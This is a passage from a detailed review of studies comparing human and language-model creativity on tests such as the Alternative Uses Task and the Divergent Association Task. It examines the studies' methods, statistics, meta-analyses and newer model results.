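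GPT-4 had the higher average on every question. Its lead for the rope was more than twice its lead for the fork, so a study using only one object could have given a misleading estimate of the lead. On the Consequences Task, GPT-4 led by .04 for sleep and .06 for walking on hands.

The paper's significance tests appear to contain an error. For each task, the researchers tested whether scores differed between people and GPT-4, whether they differed between the two questions, and whether GPT-4's lead depended on the question. The paper prints the same three F values (622.10, 584.50 and 113.80) for both tasks, although the answers were different. An F value compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. The values are plausible for the AUT, but the second, which tests the difference between questions, is far too large for the Consequences Task. People's average scores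 on the sleep and hands questions were both .67, and GPT-4's differed by only .02.

The printed tests are unreliable, so the averages in the table are a better guide. Given the spreads that the paper reports, even GPT-4's smallest lead, the .04 for sleep, is about nine times its standard error, the typical amount by which such a difference would vary by chance between samples of this size. GPT-4's higher scores on the Consequences Task are therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

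### Why match the number of ideas?

The number of uses a person lists in three minutes depends on how quickly they think of ideas, how fast they type and how hard they try, while a model's total depends largely on what the researcher asks for. If a study reports that a chatbot listed 30 uses and people listed only seven, the gap therefore partly reflects the researcher's instructions. Koivisto and Grassini, and Hubert and colleagues, removed this difference by matching the number of ideas. The models still scored higher, so their lead in these studies cannot come from listing more uses.

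Matching the number of ideas also makes the originality scores easier to compare. A chatbot that gives ten ideas has more chances to include an outstanding one than a person who gives three, but weak ideas in a long list can lower its average score. Koivisto and Grassini found both effects in their data.

Neither study can show whether people or models would produce more ideas without limits. Koivisto and Grassini acknowledge that they deliberately restricted the chatbots' output.

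Matching the number of ideas still leaves other conditions unequal. People's ideas tend to become more original as they go on, because the obvious uses come to mind first. Hubert and colleagues cite earlier research on this and suggest that a model may not need the same warm-up. If so, a 30-second limit is especially hard on people. Someone with time for only three ideas may still be listing fairly obvious uses when the time runs out, while a chatbot asked for three creative ideas can give unusual ones from the start. When Carolus and colleagues gave people two minutes and told them that quantity mattered too, the chatbots still had higher average scores but no longer had a significant lead in best ideas.

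Hubert and colleagues allowed three minutes, which makes time pressure a less likely explanation for their result. But GPT-4's answers were much longer, and that may have raised its semantic distances, so part of its lead could come from its wording.

Each study avoids the other's main weakness, since Koivisto and Grassini kept the answers short and Hubert and colleagues gave people more time. Both found that the models led, which makes it more likely that the models' ideas really did score higher. Still, time pressure could have inflated the lead in Koivisto and Grassini's study, and answer length could have inflated it in Hubert and colleagues' study. A study with short answers, several minutes per object and human raters would be a better test than either.

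### Are 151 runs like 151 people?

Both studies also treated each chatbot session as a separate person. This is reasonable for some purposes, such as judging whether a new GPT-4 session is likely to outscore a randomly chosen participant, because many sessions give a better answer than one.

But 151 people differ in age, education, experience and effort, while 151 runs of GPT-4 all come from the same model with nearly the same prompt. GPT-4's scores varied much less than people's. On the four questions in the study by Hubert and colleagues, the standard deviation of semantic distance was between .04 and .06 for people and between .01 and .02 for GPT-4.

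Extra runs give a more precise average for GPT-4 with that prompt, but they do not show how another model, or GPT-4 with different instructions, would do. A very small p-value can therefore be strong evidence about one model but weak evidence about AI in general. Koivisto and Grassini's 33 sessions came from only three chatbots, and the ratings clearly favoured just one of them over people.

Haase and Hanel avoided this problem by using one chat per object from each of five chatbots, but that left them with enough scores to detect only a very large difference. Testing many models, with many sessions of each, would avoid both problems. The researchers would then need to separate variation between models from variation between sessions of the same model.

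## Does the result hold with more time, more creative people, newer models and pooled data?

The models' lead over the average person on the AUT holds in most of these checks, though it shrinks in some. When people get more time, their best ideas match the chatbots' best, but the average chatbot idea still scores higher. The more original half of a group of students outscored ChatGPT-4o. In a product-design task, models from 2025 had more original ideas than people did. The difference between people and models is close to zero when averaged over many kinds of creative task, largely because people have done better at creative writing.

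### Two minutes instead of thirty seconds

Koivisto and Grassini gave people 30 seconds per object and told them quality mattered more than quantity. Carolus and colleagues suspected that both choices had held people back. They cited one meta-analysis in which longer time limits raised originality scores, and another in which people did better when they were told that both quality and quantity mattered.

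In January 2024 the researchers recruited 100 people online, aged 19 to 74, who spoke English as a first language. Half took the test as it was in 2023, with the same four objects. The researchers gave the other half two minutes per object, asked them for as many ideas as possible, and told them that quality and quantity both mattered. They also ran ChatGPT (versions 3.5 and 4) and Copy.ai for 11 sessions each with the old instructions and 15 each with the new ones. Google's Bard gave no usable answers to the old prompts, so they included it only in the new condition.

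Under the old conditions, the chatbots scored higher than people on both average and best ideas, as they had in 2023. Under the new conditions, they kept their lead in average ideas but had no significant lead in best ideas. Human ratings and semantic distance gave the same pattern. The result changed because people's best ideas scored higher with the new instructions and extra time, while the chatbots' scored about the same as before.

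With only 50 people, the test could have missed a real difference, but under the new conditions the chatbots' estimated lead in ratings of the best ideas was about zero. The average rating of people's ideas did not reliably improve. Extra time may let people think of a few unusual ideas but also lead them to write down more ordinary ones.

The tie in best ideas is an estimate of what would happen with lists of equal length. The new instructions set no number of ideas, so the researchers adjusted for list length statistically afterwards instead of matching counts. Their adjustment assumes that each extra idea raises the expected best score by the same amount, but the tenth idea probably adds less than the second. The study also can't separate the effect of extra time from the effect of the new instructions, because the same people got both.

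The human ratings were much less consistent than in 2023. Two student assistants rated each answer after a short slide presentation, and their agreement was .41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect (Krippendorff's alpha). For the chatbots' answers, it was .30. Random errors in ratings make real differences harder to detect. Semantic distance has no such errors and showed the same pattern, which makes the result more credible.

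Carolus and colleagues also tested 50 other people on the Remote Associates Task, a convergent test in which the answer is a word that goes with three others, such as "snow" for "flake", "mobile" and "cone". People had 15 seconds per puzzle and solved 13 of 30 on average, while GPT-4 solved 24. The chatbots as a group did better than people on the medium and hard puzzles but had no reliable lead on the easy ones. The researchers suspect that the time limit again explains part of the chatbots' advantage.

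### How hard do paid participants try?

Carolus and colleagues warn that some participants may have put in little effort and done the task only for the money. They paid £2.70 for the shorter session (about 12 minutes) and £4.50 for the longer one (about 18 minutes). The same worry applies to most of the larger comparisons. In their overview of earlier studies, Domanti and colleagues list paid online participants as a main limitation of the work by Haase and Hanel, Koivisto and Grassini, and Hubert and colleagues.

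Part of the models' lead could reflect effort instead of ability. People who type two obvious uses and wait for the clock to run out lower the human average. A chatbot can give poor answers too, but not because it is bored or hurrying to finish. None of these studies measured effort, so nobody knows how much of the lead it explains. It is unlikely to explain all of it, since the chatbots in the 2023 study stayed ahead after the researchers left out the lowest-scoring people.

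Whether low effort makes a comparison unfair depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company choosing between online workers and a chatbot for ideas wants to know what those workers will write, including the ones who rush. But psychologists use divergent-thinking tests to estimate creative potential, which half-hearted answers measure poorly.

Domanti and colleagues tested their 81 psychology students one at a time in a quiet room with an experimenter. They think psychology students may also be more motivated than other people. Human raters gave the average student about 2.04 out of 5 for originality and ChatGPT-4o 1.99, so the lead that models usually have disappeared. This is only weak evidence that motivated people do better, because the students spoke their answers instead of typing them, and ChatGPT-4o gave nearly three times as many ideas, which may have lowered its average.

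### The more original half of the students

We can learn little about the most creative people from averages, so the table compares the 81 ChatGPT-4o chats with the less and more original halves of Domanti and colleagues' students, using the human ratings. Each idea count covers both objects.

| Measure | ChatGPT-4o | Less original students | More original students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average originality | 1.99 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
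| Lowest and highest individual average | 1.93–2.07 | 1.57–2.00 | 2.02–2.44 |
| Average originality of top three ideas | 2.25 | 2.00 | 2.59 |
| Highest individual average for top three ideas | 3.50 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Average number of ideas | 43.8 | 12.2 | 19.1 |

The researchers had predicted that ChatGPT-4o would score between the two halves. But they divided the students by the same ratings they used to compare them with the model, so any model near the human average would have scored between them. A better way to test whether creative people outscore a model is to identify those people first with a different test.

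The top three ideas are more informative. Averaged over both halves, the more original students' top three scored about 2.30, slightly above ChatGPT-4o's 2.25, even though the students had only about 19 ideas from which the top three could come, compared with 44 per chat for ChatGPT-4o.

These students were only the upper half of a group of psychology students. Carolus and colleagues point out that designers, writers or serious amateur artists might do better than a general sample.

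### Why a model's scores bunch near the middle

ChatGPT-4o's 81 averages ranged from 1.93 to 2.07, while the students' ranged from 1.57 to 2.44. One reason for ChatGPT-4o's narrower range is that all the chats came from a single model, as did the 151 GPT-4 runs in the study by Hubert and colleagues.

List length also matters. Random differences between ideas partly cancel out in an average, and they cancel out more in a longer list. If individual ideas vary equally, the spread of the averages shrinks with the square root of the number of ideas. ChatGPT-4o gave about 44 ideas per chat and the students gave about 16 each, so its averages should vary about 0.6 times as much as theirs:

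√(16 / 44) ≈ 0.60

The standard deviation of all the students' averages was about .11. If each student had listed 44 ideas, it would still have been at least about .06, even if the students differed only by chance. ChatGPT-4o's standard deviation was .03, so longer lists probably explain only part of the difference.

Dolan (2025), in *Despite the hype, generative AI hasn’t outshined humans in creative idea generation*, interviewed two creativity researchers, Alwin de Rooij and Michael Mose Biskjaer, who suggest another reason. They think a model asked for a creative idea gives the most likely one, based on what people have often called creative. Such an idea would be better than an obvious one but rarely exceptional. This is a plausible guess that they have not tested.

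People's scores vary much more than models' scores, so some people will nearly always outscore a model that beats the average person. Suppose people's scores follow a bell curve and a model always scores half a standard deviation above their average. Then 31% of people would beat it. If its lead were a full standard deviation, 16% still would. The best people outscore the model in both cases, so that finding is not very informative without the share of people who do.

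### Do models reach the human top 10%?

To test whether model creativity had peaked, Haase and colleagues gave the AUT to 14 models in March 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek R1. They scored the answers with the Open Creativity Scoring software and compared the scores with those of the 151 people in the study by Hubert and colleagues. Every model beat the average person. With a prompt that asked for creative and unconventional uses, the models' averages ranged from the 66th to the 78th percentile of the human scores.

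Only 3 of 1,061 model responses (0.28%) reached the human top 10%. Dividing 10% by 0.28%, the researchers conclude that people are about 36 times more likely than models to produce standout ideas.

This conclusion appears to rest on a misunderstanding of what the figure of 1,061 counts. The researchers asked each model for 100 uses per object, so 14 models would have produced far more ideas than that. In the preprint, Haase and colleagues list 56 scores from the creative prompt for most models and 112 for the others, or four and eight for each of the 14 objects. Each "response" therefore seems to be a whole list of up to 100 ideas, given a single score.

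A list of 100 ideas could include ten brilliant ones and still have an ordinary average. People in the comparison group gave about seven ideas per object, so their averages could more easily be very high or very low. The 0.28% suggests that models rarely sustain top-10% quality over a very long list, but it does not measure how often they produce a single outstanding idea.

The percentiles are also approximate. People gave uses for a fork and a rope, while the models gave uses for a fork and 13 other objects. Originality scores depend heavily on the object. The prompt specified brief descriptions but no word limit, so longer answers may have raised the models' scores.

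In other AUT results, the models rank closer to the top. In Haase and Hanel's study, about 9 in 100 people outscored GPT-4. In the replication by Carolus and colleagues, the highest human and chatbot ratings were both 5 out of 5, and the highest semantic distances were 1.11 for people and 1.20 for chatbots. The researchers note that this contradicts the earlier claim that the best humans outperform AI. On the DAT, however, the most creative people lead by a clear margin, according to the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most*.

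The results are mixed on whether the best human performers beat the models. GPT-4 outscored most people on the AUT in 2023, but several students had better ideas than ChatGPT-4o in 2025. The studies used different people, instructions and raters, and none recruited people for their creative achievements.

### Models from 2025 on a design task

*Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* tests newer models, though on product design instead of the AUT. The researchers compared 140 paid online participants with seven models, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025. Each participant invented one new feature for each of ten products, such as a backpack, a refrigerator and a chef's knife. Each task required a single idea, so models couldn't gain by writing longer lists.

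Some participants started from a need that users of the product might have. Others had to borrow a property from an unrelated thing that the researchers chose at random, such as a cactus when improving a backpack. The models got the same two kinds of task. The researchers then had o3 rewrite all 2,800 ideas as product descriptions of one or two sentences, to remove differences in style and length. About ten people rated each idea from 1 to 5 for originality, feasibility, usefulness and whether it was worth investing in.

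The models' ideas were more original on average in both tasks. When the task supplied a random source of inspiration, people scored 2.93 for originality, o3 scored 3.83 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3.76. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 3.02, which was not reliably higher than people's score. When the task started from a user's need, people scored 2.57 and all seven models scored significantly higher. Raters also found the models' ideas more useful and more worth investing in, but less feasible.

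Across all the ideas, originality and feasibility were negatively correlated (−.74), so the more original ideas were usually harder to make. People's advantage in feasibility may therefore come partly from their ideas being less original.

A random source of inspiration raised people's average originality by 0.36 points but gave the models no overall benefit. The researchers suggest that models may already produce remote ideas without help. In line with this, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did benefit when the source was very different from the product.

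The researchers also compared the most original 10% of people's ideas with the most original 10% of the models'. With a random source, people's top ideas were about as original as the models', or slightly more so, depending on the analysis, but people's ideas scored 0.81 points lower for usefulness. One participant, inspired by a pickle, proposed a green desk that smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed. Raters gave it 4.78 for originality and 1.22 for usefulness. When people started from a user's need, their top ideas were about as useful as the models' but less original.

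If a creative idea must be useful as well as original, these results favour the models even at the top. An AUT scorer who judged only originality might have rated the models and people equally there. AUT scores may therefore be too high for people whose strangest ideas would not work.

Having o3 rewrite the ideas could have given its own ideas an advantage, but a pilot study without rewriting ranked the models in the same order. The participants were paid online workers, so the concern about effort applies here too. All seven models are from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released newer ones, so the results may understate what current models can do.

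### Do newer and larger models score higher?

Haase and colleagues found no evidence that models had become more creative in the 18 to 24 months before their tests. For the AUT, this finding depends on a comparison with GPT-4 in March 2023, which used the same scoring software and five objects. GPT-4 averaged 3.22 for originality, while the average in the 2025 data was 3.67. The researchers treat this as no change because the difference was not statistically significant (p = .059).

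But the later score was 0.45 points higher, a very large difference relative to the spread of scores (d = 1.41). With so few objects, even a difference this large can fail to reach statistical significance. The AUT results therefore fit improvement better than a peak, although the tests also differed in their prompts and in the number of ideas. The evidence for a decline comes from the DAT, on which GPT-4o scored lower than GPT-4 had in 2023.

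Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, found that divergent scores do not rise steadily as models become larger or newer. They used problems that call for unusual uses of everyday objects, along with research and story-writing tasks. At each step of an answer, they had the model write ten possible continuations and grouped those that meant the same thing. They then calculated the semantic entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its choices over different meanings:

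H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of one group of meanings, and the sum covers all the groups. If all ten continuations mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they fall into five equally likely groups, it is log 5, or about 1.61. The score rises when a model's continuations go in more directions, but not when they reword the same idea.

The entropy stayed about the same or fell as models became larger or newer, both in Vicuna, an older model family, and across three versions of Meta's Llama 3, which had between 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Tan and colleagues suggest that developers now train models so strongly towards correct answers that the models explore fewer alternatives.

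No people took this test, so it can't show whether people or models would do better. It also measures the variety of a model's possible next steps more directly than the originality of its ideas. A model could consider only three directions, all of them excellent. Higher entropy did tend to go with more novel final answers, so the measure is relevant to originality. But the results on model size and age come from older models, so they can't show whether the newest ones have improved.

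The design study also gives little support for a simple rule that newer models score higher. Its two highest-scoring models were from 2025, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, also from 2025, scored significantly lower than both when the task supplied a random source.

### Two meta-analyses

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) covers 28 studies with 8,214 participants, found in a search up to May 2025. Some of the studies tested people who worked with an AI system. The direct comparison between people and models used 100 estimates from 21 studies with 4,582 participants.

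The researchers express each estimate as Hedges' g, which is d with a small correction for sample size. A positive value favours the models. The table gives the overall result and some results for particular tasks and models, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison with people | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All estimates | −0.05 | −0.26 to 0.16 |
| AUT | 0.86 | 0.36 to 1.35 |
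| Consequences Task | 1.22 | 0.02 to 2.42 |
| Creative writing | −0.72 | −1.01 to −0.42 |
| GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.13 to 0.87 |

Across the pooled data, the overall difference is close to zero and not statistically significant. On the AUT, however, the models lead by 0.86, similar to the lead Koivisto and Grassini found. The pooled results therefore match those of the single studies when the task is the same.

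*Has AI Surpassed Humans in Creative Idea Generation?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2025) combined 115 estimates from 17 studies and also found no significant overall difference, though the average slightly favoured the models. The models' apparent advantage in originality depended on a few studies with very large effects and disappeared when the researchers adjusted for them. The researchers also found no significant difference from people when they analysed GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 separately.

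Dolan reports that the 17 studies date from January 2022 to January 2025 and that the judges did not know which ideas came from a machine. De Rooij and Biskjaer told Dolan that the variation between studies surprised them. They also called their analysis early and relatively small.

The two meta-analyses cover overlapping periods and much the same question, so they are not fully independent confirmations. They also disagree about GPT-4, for which Holzner and colleagues found a significant advantage.

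### Why the overall average is close to zero

An average over many tasks depends on which tasks researchers happened to study. In the review by Holzner and colleagues, 48 of the 127 estimates concern creative writing and only 12 concern the AUT. An equal mix of the two would give an average of about 0.07, even though models lead by a wide margin on one task and people do on the other. The overall result of zero therefore does not mean that people and models are equally good at each task.

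The estimates vary widely between comparisons. Holzner and colleagues put the variance of the true differences at 1.08, a standard deviation of about 1.04. If those differences follow a bell curve, the true difference in a new comparison could plausibly fall anywhere from about −2.1 to 2.0, a range that includes very large advantages for either models or humans. The overall average is therefore almost useless for predicting the result of a new study, unless that study has the same mix of tasks and models.

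Older models also lower the average. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are the most common models in the review. One creative-writing study contributes 12 estimates, several of them for weak early models such as Alpaca and Dolly. Nearly all the models in the review, including those that did well, were out of date by late 2026.

One study of 467 people, which covered divergent thinking, problem solving and writing, has an especially large influence because it supplies 52 of the 100 estimates in the direct comparison. When Holzner and colleagues left out one estimate at a time, the average stayed between −0.08 and −0.02. They take this to mean that no single study drives the result, but they didn't test removing all 52 estimates together. Estimates from the same study also tend to be similar, so treating them as independent probably makes the confidence interval too narrow.

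The same problem affects the comparison of different kinds of people. Models outscored members of the general public by 0.92, while academics outscored models by 0.22. The "academic" label is too unreliable to show that educated or motivated people do better, because that group includes the study with 52 estimates and the paid online participants tested by Haase and Hanel and by Hubert and colleagues.

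Missing studies could also bias the average. If researchers publish whatever they find, small studies should scatter evenly around the average. Holzner and colleagues found too few small studies favouring the models. They used trim-and-fill, which adds imaginary studies to balance the scatter. It added 24 estimates and changed the result to 0.36 in favour of the models, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.60.

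That correction assumes the gap comes from missing studies. It could also come from real differences between tasks, for example if writing studies, in which people do well, tend to be smaller than AUT studies. De Rooij and Biskjaer found no sign of publication bias in their own set. The corrected figure therefore shows how easily the overall average can change sign, but it is not a better estimate of the models' lead.

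## Do models name less related words than people, and does that show creativity?

On the Divergent Association Task (DAT), the best models name words that are less related to each other than most people's. The highest-scoring model in a 2026 study had about the same average score as the top tenth of people. But a program that picks nouns at random can also score very highly, so a high score alone doesn't show creativity. Among models, higher DAT scores go with better creative writing but not with more varied answers.

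### Ten words and one score

The DAT requires ten nouns that differ from one another in all their meanings and uses, and it excludes proper nouns and technical terms. *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity* (Olson, Nahas and colleagues, 2021) introduced the test with 8,914 participants.

Everyone gives the same number of answers, so fluency can't affect the score. Each answer is a single word, so elaboration can't raise the score as it can on the AUT. The test has no time limit, and the people Hubert and colleagues tested took about two minutes on average.

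The score is the average semantic distance between the words, multiplied by 100:

DAT = 100 × [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ (1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ))

Here n is the number of scored words, each v is a word's vector, and the sum covers every pair of words once. Scorers normally use the first seven valid words, which make 21 pairs. This way, a list with one or two misspellings can still be scored.

The invented vectors used earlier for "brick" (3, 4, 0), "wall" (4, 3, 0) and "paint" (0, 3, 4) give a three-word example.

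- Brick and wall are .04 apart, and brick and paint are .52 apart.
- For wall and paint, the products add up to 0 + 9 + 0 = 9. The cosine is 9/25 = .36, and the distance is .64.
- The average is (.04 + .52 + .64) / 3 = .40, so the score is 40.

If we replace "wall" with "justice", whose vector is (5, 0, 0), the new word's distance is .40 from "brick" and 1 from "paint". The average distance rises to (.52 + .40 + 1) / 3 = .64, and the score rises to 64. The earlier score was lower because one pair of words was closely related. Real scores mostly fall between 50 and 100.

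### Early results for GPT-4

*Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) compared five models with 8,572 people. GPT-4 scored 89.1, higher than 96.1% of the people. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.8, a little above the human average, and the three smaller models scored lower.

These scores come from greedy search, a setting in which the model always picks the most likely next word. A model then gives essentially the same list every time, so the 96% reflects one good list from GPT-4, not its usual performance. When Chen and Ding let the models pick words partly at random, the other four models scored higher but less reliably, and GPT-4 did not improve.

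Hubert and colleagues gave people and GPT-4 the same DAT instructions. GPT-4 averaged 84.56 and people averaged 76.95, a gap of about 1.2 times the standard deviation of people's scores. If those scores followed a bell curve, GPT-4's average would be higher than about 89% of them.

Part of this lead may come from mixing physical things with abstract ideas. The 20 words people gave most often were all physical things, such as dog, car and cloud, while GPT-4's most common words included freedom, democracy and philosophy. The researchers suggest this difference could bias the scores towards GPT-4. But the instructions list concepts among the permitted nouns, so people could have named abstract ideas too.

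Rare words are a more serious problem. They appear in few contexts in the software's training text, so their vectors are less reliable, and lists with rarer words tend to score higher. Chen and Ding therefore compared models and people at the same level of word rarity. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo still scored above the average person, but GPT-4's lead was smaller.

### A hundred thousand people

The largest comparison is by Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*. They used lists from 100,000 people in five English-speaking countries, with equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers from each of five age groups. Each model took the test 500 times.

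In the main comparison, GPT-4 had the highest score and was the only model to score significantly above people. Google's Gemini Pro did not differ significantly from people. Anthropic's Claude 3 did not differ significantly from Gemini Pro, but it scored significantly below people. Vicuna, a much smaller open model, tied with GPT-3.5 and scored higher than some larger models. GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, scored well below the original.

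The researchers then added models released up to June 2025. Several beat the average person, but none reached the average of the top half of people. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, likewise conclude that models usually beat average people on divergent-thinking tasks but that the best people lead in large samples.

This result calls for caution because the researchers picked the top people by their scores on the same test, so those groups include people who happened to produce an unusually good list that day. The researchers did not pick the best runs of each model in the same way.

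A model's ranking against people also depends heavily on which people were tested. GPT-4's best average in this study, 85.6, was higher than the scores of 72% of the 100,000 people, and it would have beaten many more of the people in other studies. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used a pool of 26,585 people who averaged 80.86, almost four points more than the participants in the study by Hubert and colleagues.

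Newer models also score higher. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, gave the DAT to 55 models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came first with an average of 91.72. The table shows the percentage of people each score would beat. The 72% is an actual count, and the other percentages are estimates that assume people's scores follow a bell curve.

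| Human sample | Average (standard deviation) | Share beaten by 85.6 | Share beaten by 91.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubert and colleagues, 151 people | 76.95 (6.13) | 92% | 99% |
| Olson and colleagues, 8,914 people | 78.4 (6.4) | 87% | 98% |
| Zhuo and colleagues, 26,585 people | 80.86 (6.58) | 76% | 95% |
| Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, 100,000 people | – | 72% | – |

Differences in motivation could explain some of this. Hubert and colleagues paid their participants, while the 100,000 people heard about the test from the news, social media or friends and went to its website. People who seek out a creativity test may try harder or be better at it.

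If we again assume that scores follow a bell curve, the top tenth of people would average about 90 in Olson and colleagues' sample and about 92 in Zhuo and colleagues' sample. GPT-5.4's score of 91.72 is between these averages. The top tenth of people therefore clearly outscore models released up to mid-2025, but that lead had largely disappeared by 2026.

### Temperature, instructions and model size

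A model's score depends partly on its temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely words. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues ran GPT-4 at temperatures of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Its average score rose with each increase, and the 85.6 comes from the highest setting. Chen and Ding found no such benefit for GPT-4, but they only tested temperatures up to 1. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) tested many newer models and found that higher temperatures raised the scores of some model families and lowered those of others.

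Hints about strategy also change a model's score. When Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose words with varied origins, both scored higher than with the standard instructions. Telling them to rely on opposites lowered their scores, because opposites such as "light" and "darkness" appear in similar contexts and so have similar vectors. People got no such hints, so the study doesn't show whether they would benefit as much.

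These choices can change a model's rank. GPT-4 Turbo did poorly in the study by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, but it averaged 87.90 in the study by Schapiro and colleagues, which used a different prompt and temperatures between 1 and 2. That average is higher than the one Hubert and colleagues reported for the original GPT-4.

Zhuo and colleagues collected 700 lists from each of 35 models, which ranged from 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters. Larger models scored higher overall, but the gains shrank as the models grew. The researchers call this diminishing returns, but the curve from their equation peaks at roughly 100 billion parameters and is about three points lower at a trillion. The type of curve they chose has only one bend, which could exaggerate the fall. They also had to estimate the sizes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but the pattern remained when they left those out.

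### Random words also score highly

The DAT measures only how unrelated the words are. People find unrelated words hard to produce because one word brings similar words to mind, but a computer can draw them from a dictionary.

Chen and Ding tried this with nouns drawn at random from WordNet, a database of English words. The random lists outscored most people and most models. Nakajima and colleagues repeated the test 500 times with newer models, and no model family beat the random lists at any temperature. They used Sentence-BERT, a program whose word vectors depend less on how common a word is, so the problem with rare words doesn't fully explain the result.

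The comparison is slightly biased against the models. WordNet contains many technical terms, which the DAT's rules forbid but the software doesn't remove. A model that follows the rules therefore has fewer distant words to choose from.

Schapiro and colleagues wrote a program that does better than chance. It starts with a random noun and repeatedly adds the noun that is, on average, farthest from those already on the list. It averaged 94.1, compared with 81.1 for the language models and 78.4 for people. (The first two figures average three sets of word vectors, while the human figure uses one.) Nobody would call this program creative, because it works by searching about 42,000 nouns and measuring distances.

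Language models don't have direct access to the distances that the scorers use, and they don't just produce random words. When Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues asked for ten words without saying that the words should differ, every model scored lower than with the DAT instructions. Chen and Ding found the same pattern. The models therefore respond to the request for unrelated words. This shows that they understand the task, but it doesn't show how they choose the words.

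Models may have learned from text about the test that a good strategy is to take each word from a different field, as in this list from GPT-5.4: quasar, moss, anvil, melody, verdict, bacterium, glacier, silk, hunger, algorithm. Nakajima and colleagues looked for signs of this by asking models for ten words that "maximize the Divergent Association Task (DAT) score", without explaining what the test measures or asking for words that differ. Most model families still scored higher than with the ordinary instructions, so they must have learned something about the test.

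That doesn't prove the models relied on this knowledge when the prompt didn't name the test. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the models had seen the DAT, because most companies don't disclose their training data. A person who has read about the test could use the same strategy, but most participants probably haven't read about it.

### Adding a cue word

Nakajima and colleagues argue that the DAT measures novelty but not whether an answer is appropriate. In their conditional version (CDAT), the test-taker names ten nouns that differ as much as possible from one another but are all associated with a cue word. For the cue "unity", Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers included fragmentation, harmony, coalition and relationship.

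The researchers calculate two numbers. Novelty uses the DAT formula. Appropriateness measures how close the words are to the cue:

appropriateness = 100 × average of (1 + cos(cue, word))

A word unrelated to the cue scores about 100 for appropriateness, and a word with the same vector as the cue scores 200. To qualify, a model must name words that are significantly more appropriate than randomly drawn nouns across 539 cues. Its final score is then its novelty score alone.

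Choosing words close to the cue conflicts with choosing words far from each other. Two words that each have a cosine of .9 with the cue can have a cosine distance of at most .38 between them, while two words that each have a cosine of .5 with the cue can be up to 1.5 apart. Looser associations therefore leave room for higher novelty.

The new test changed the ranking. Smaller, faster models generally had the highest scores, while larger, more advanced ones stayed closer to the cue and scored lower on novelty. The researchers suggest that training models to be safe and follow instructions makes their answers more appropriate but less creative, though they haven't tested this.

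Schapiro and colleagues also ran the CDAT, and their results show how much a model's rank can change between the DAT and the CDAT. The table gives scores for five of OpenAI's models. The DAT and CDAT columns use different word vectors, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Model | DAT | CDAT (novelty) | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.72 | 68.63 | 143.70 |
| GPT-5 | 89.65 | 69.76 | 142.26 |
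| GPT-4 Turbo | 87.90 | 66.92 | 144.02 |
| GPT-5 nano | 80.66 | 63.11 | 147.95 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.94 | 72.66 | 132.92 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the five models, has the lowest DAT score but comes first on the CDAT. Its words were also the least appropriate. GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, comes last on the CDAT, so smaller models do not always score higher.

The CDAT is an improvement because it excludes purely random words, but its standard for appropriateness is low. Every model that Nakajima and colleagues tested met the standard at every temperature, and exceeding it doesn't raise a model's score. A program could therefore score well by choosing words only slightly more relevant than random ones. A high CDAT score may mean that a model is creative, or that it follows the cue less closely.

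Human answers could help settle which balance is best, but the researchers had only 99 lists from 11 people and treat their comparison with models as exploratory. Smaller models were closer to these people on novelty, and many advanced models gave words closer to the cue than people did.

### Do high-scoring models do better on other creative tasks?

A test that a simple program can beat can still be useful if models with high scores also do well at creative work. Schapiro and colleagues compared models' DAT scores with their results on seven benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for models).

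More capable models tend to do better at most things, so a correlation between the DAT and a creative benchmark could reflect general ability. To check for this, the researchers used each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, to predict its score on each creative benchmark. They then correlated the DAT with the part of the benchmark score that MMLU-Pro didn't predict. Stars mark statistically significant results.

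| Creative benchmark | Number of models | Correlation with DAT | After removing general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, compared by users | 54 | .49* | .39* |
| Writing, judged by a Claude model | 35 | .76* | .53* |
| Stories with required elements, judged by several models | 21 | .61* | .68* |
| Combining unrelated concepts | 20 | .69* | .32 |
| Scientific ideas | 28 | .23 | .20 |
| Variety of repeated answers | 25 | .30 | −.01 |
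| Variety and quality of repeated answers | 27 | .06 | .08 |

The figures in the last column often rest on fewer models, because some had no exam score.

The DAT predicted creative writing best. It was the only test in the study that correlated significantly with all three writing benchmarks both before and after the researchers removed the effect of general ability. The Remote Associates Test, which asks for a word that links three others, also correlated with writing, but its correlations fell to between .08 and .28 after that adjustment. The CDAT did worse than the DAT, with correlations of .00, .04 and .29, none of them significant. This evidence suggests that the smaller models that do well on the CDAT are not better writers.

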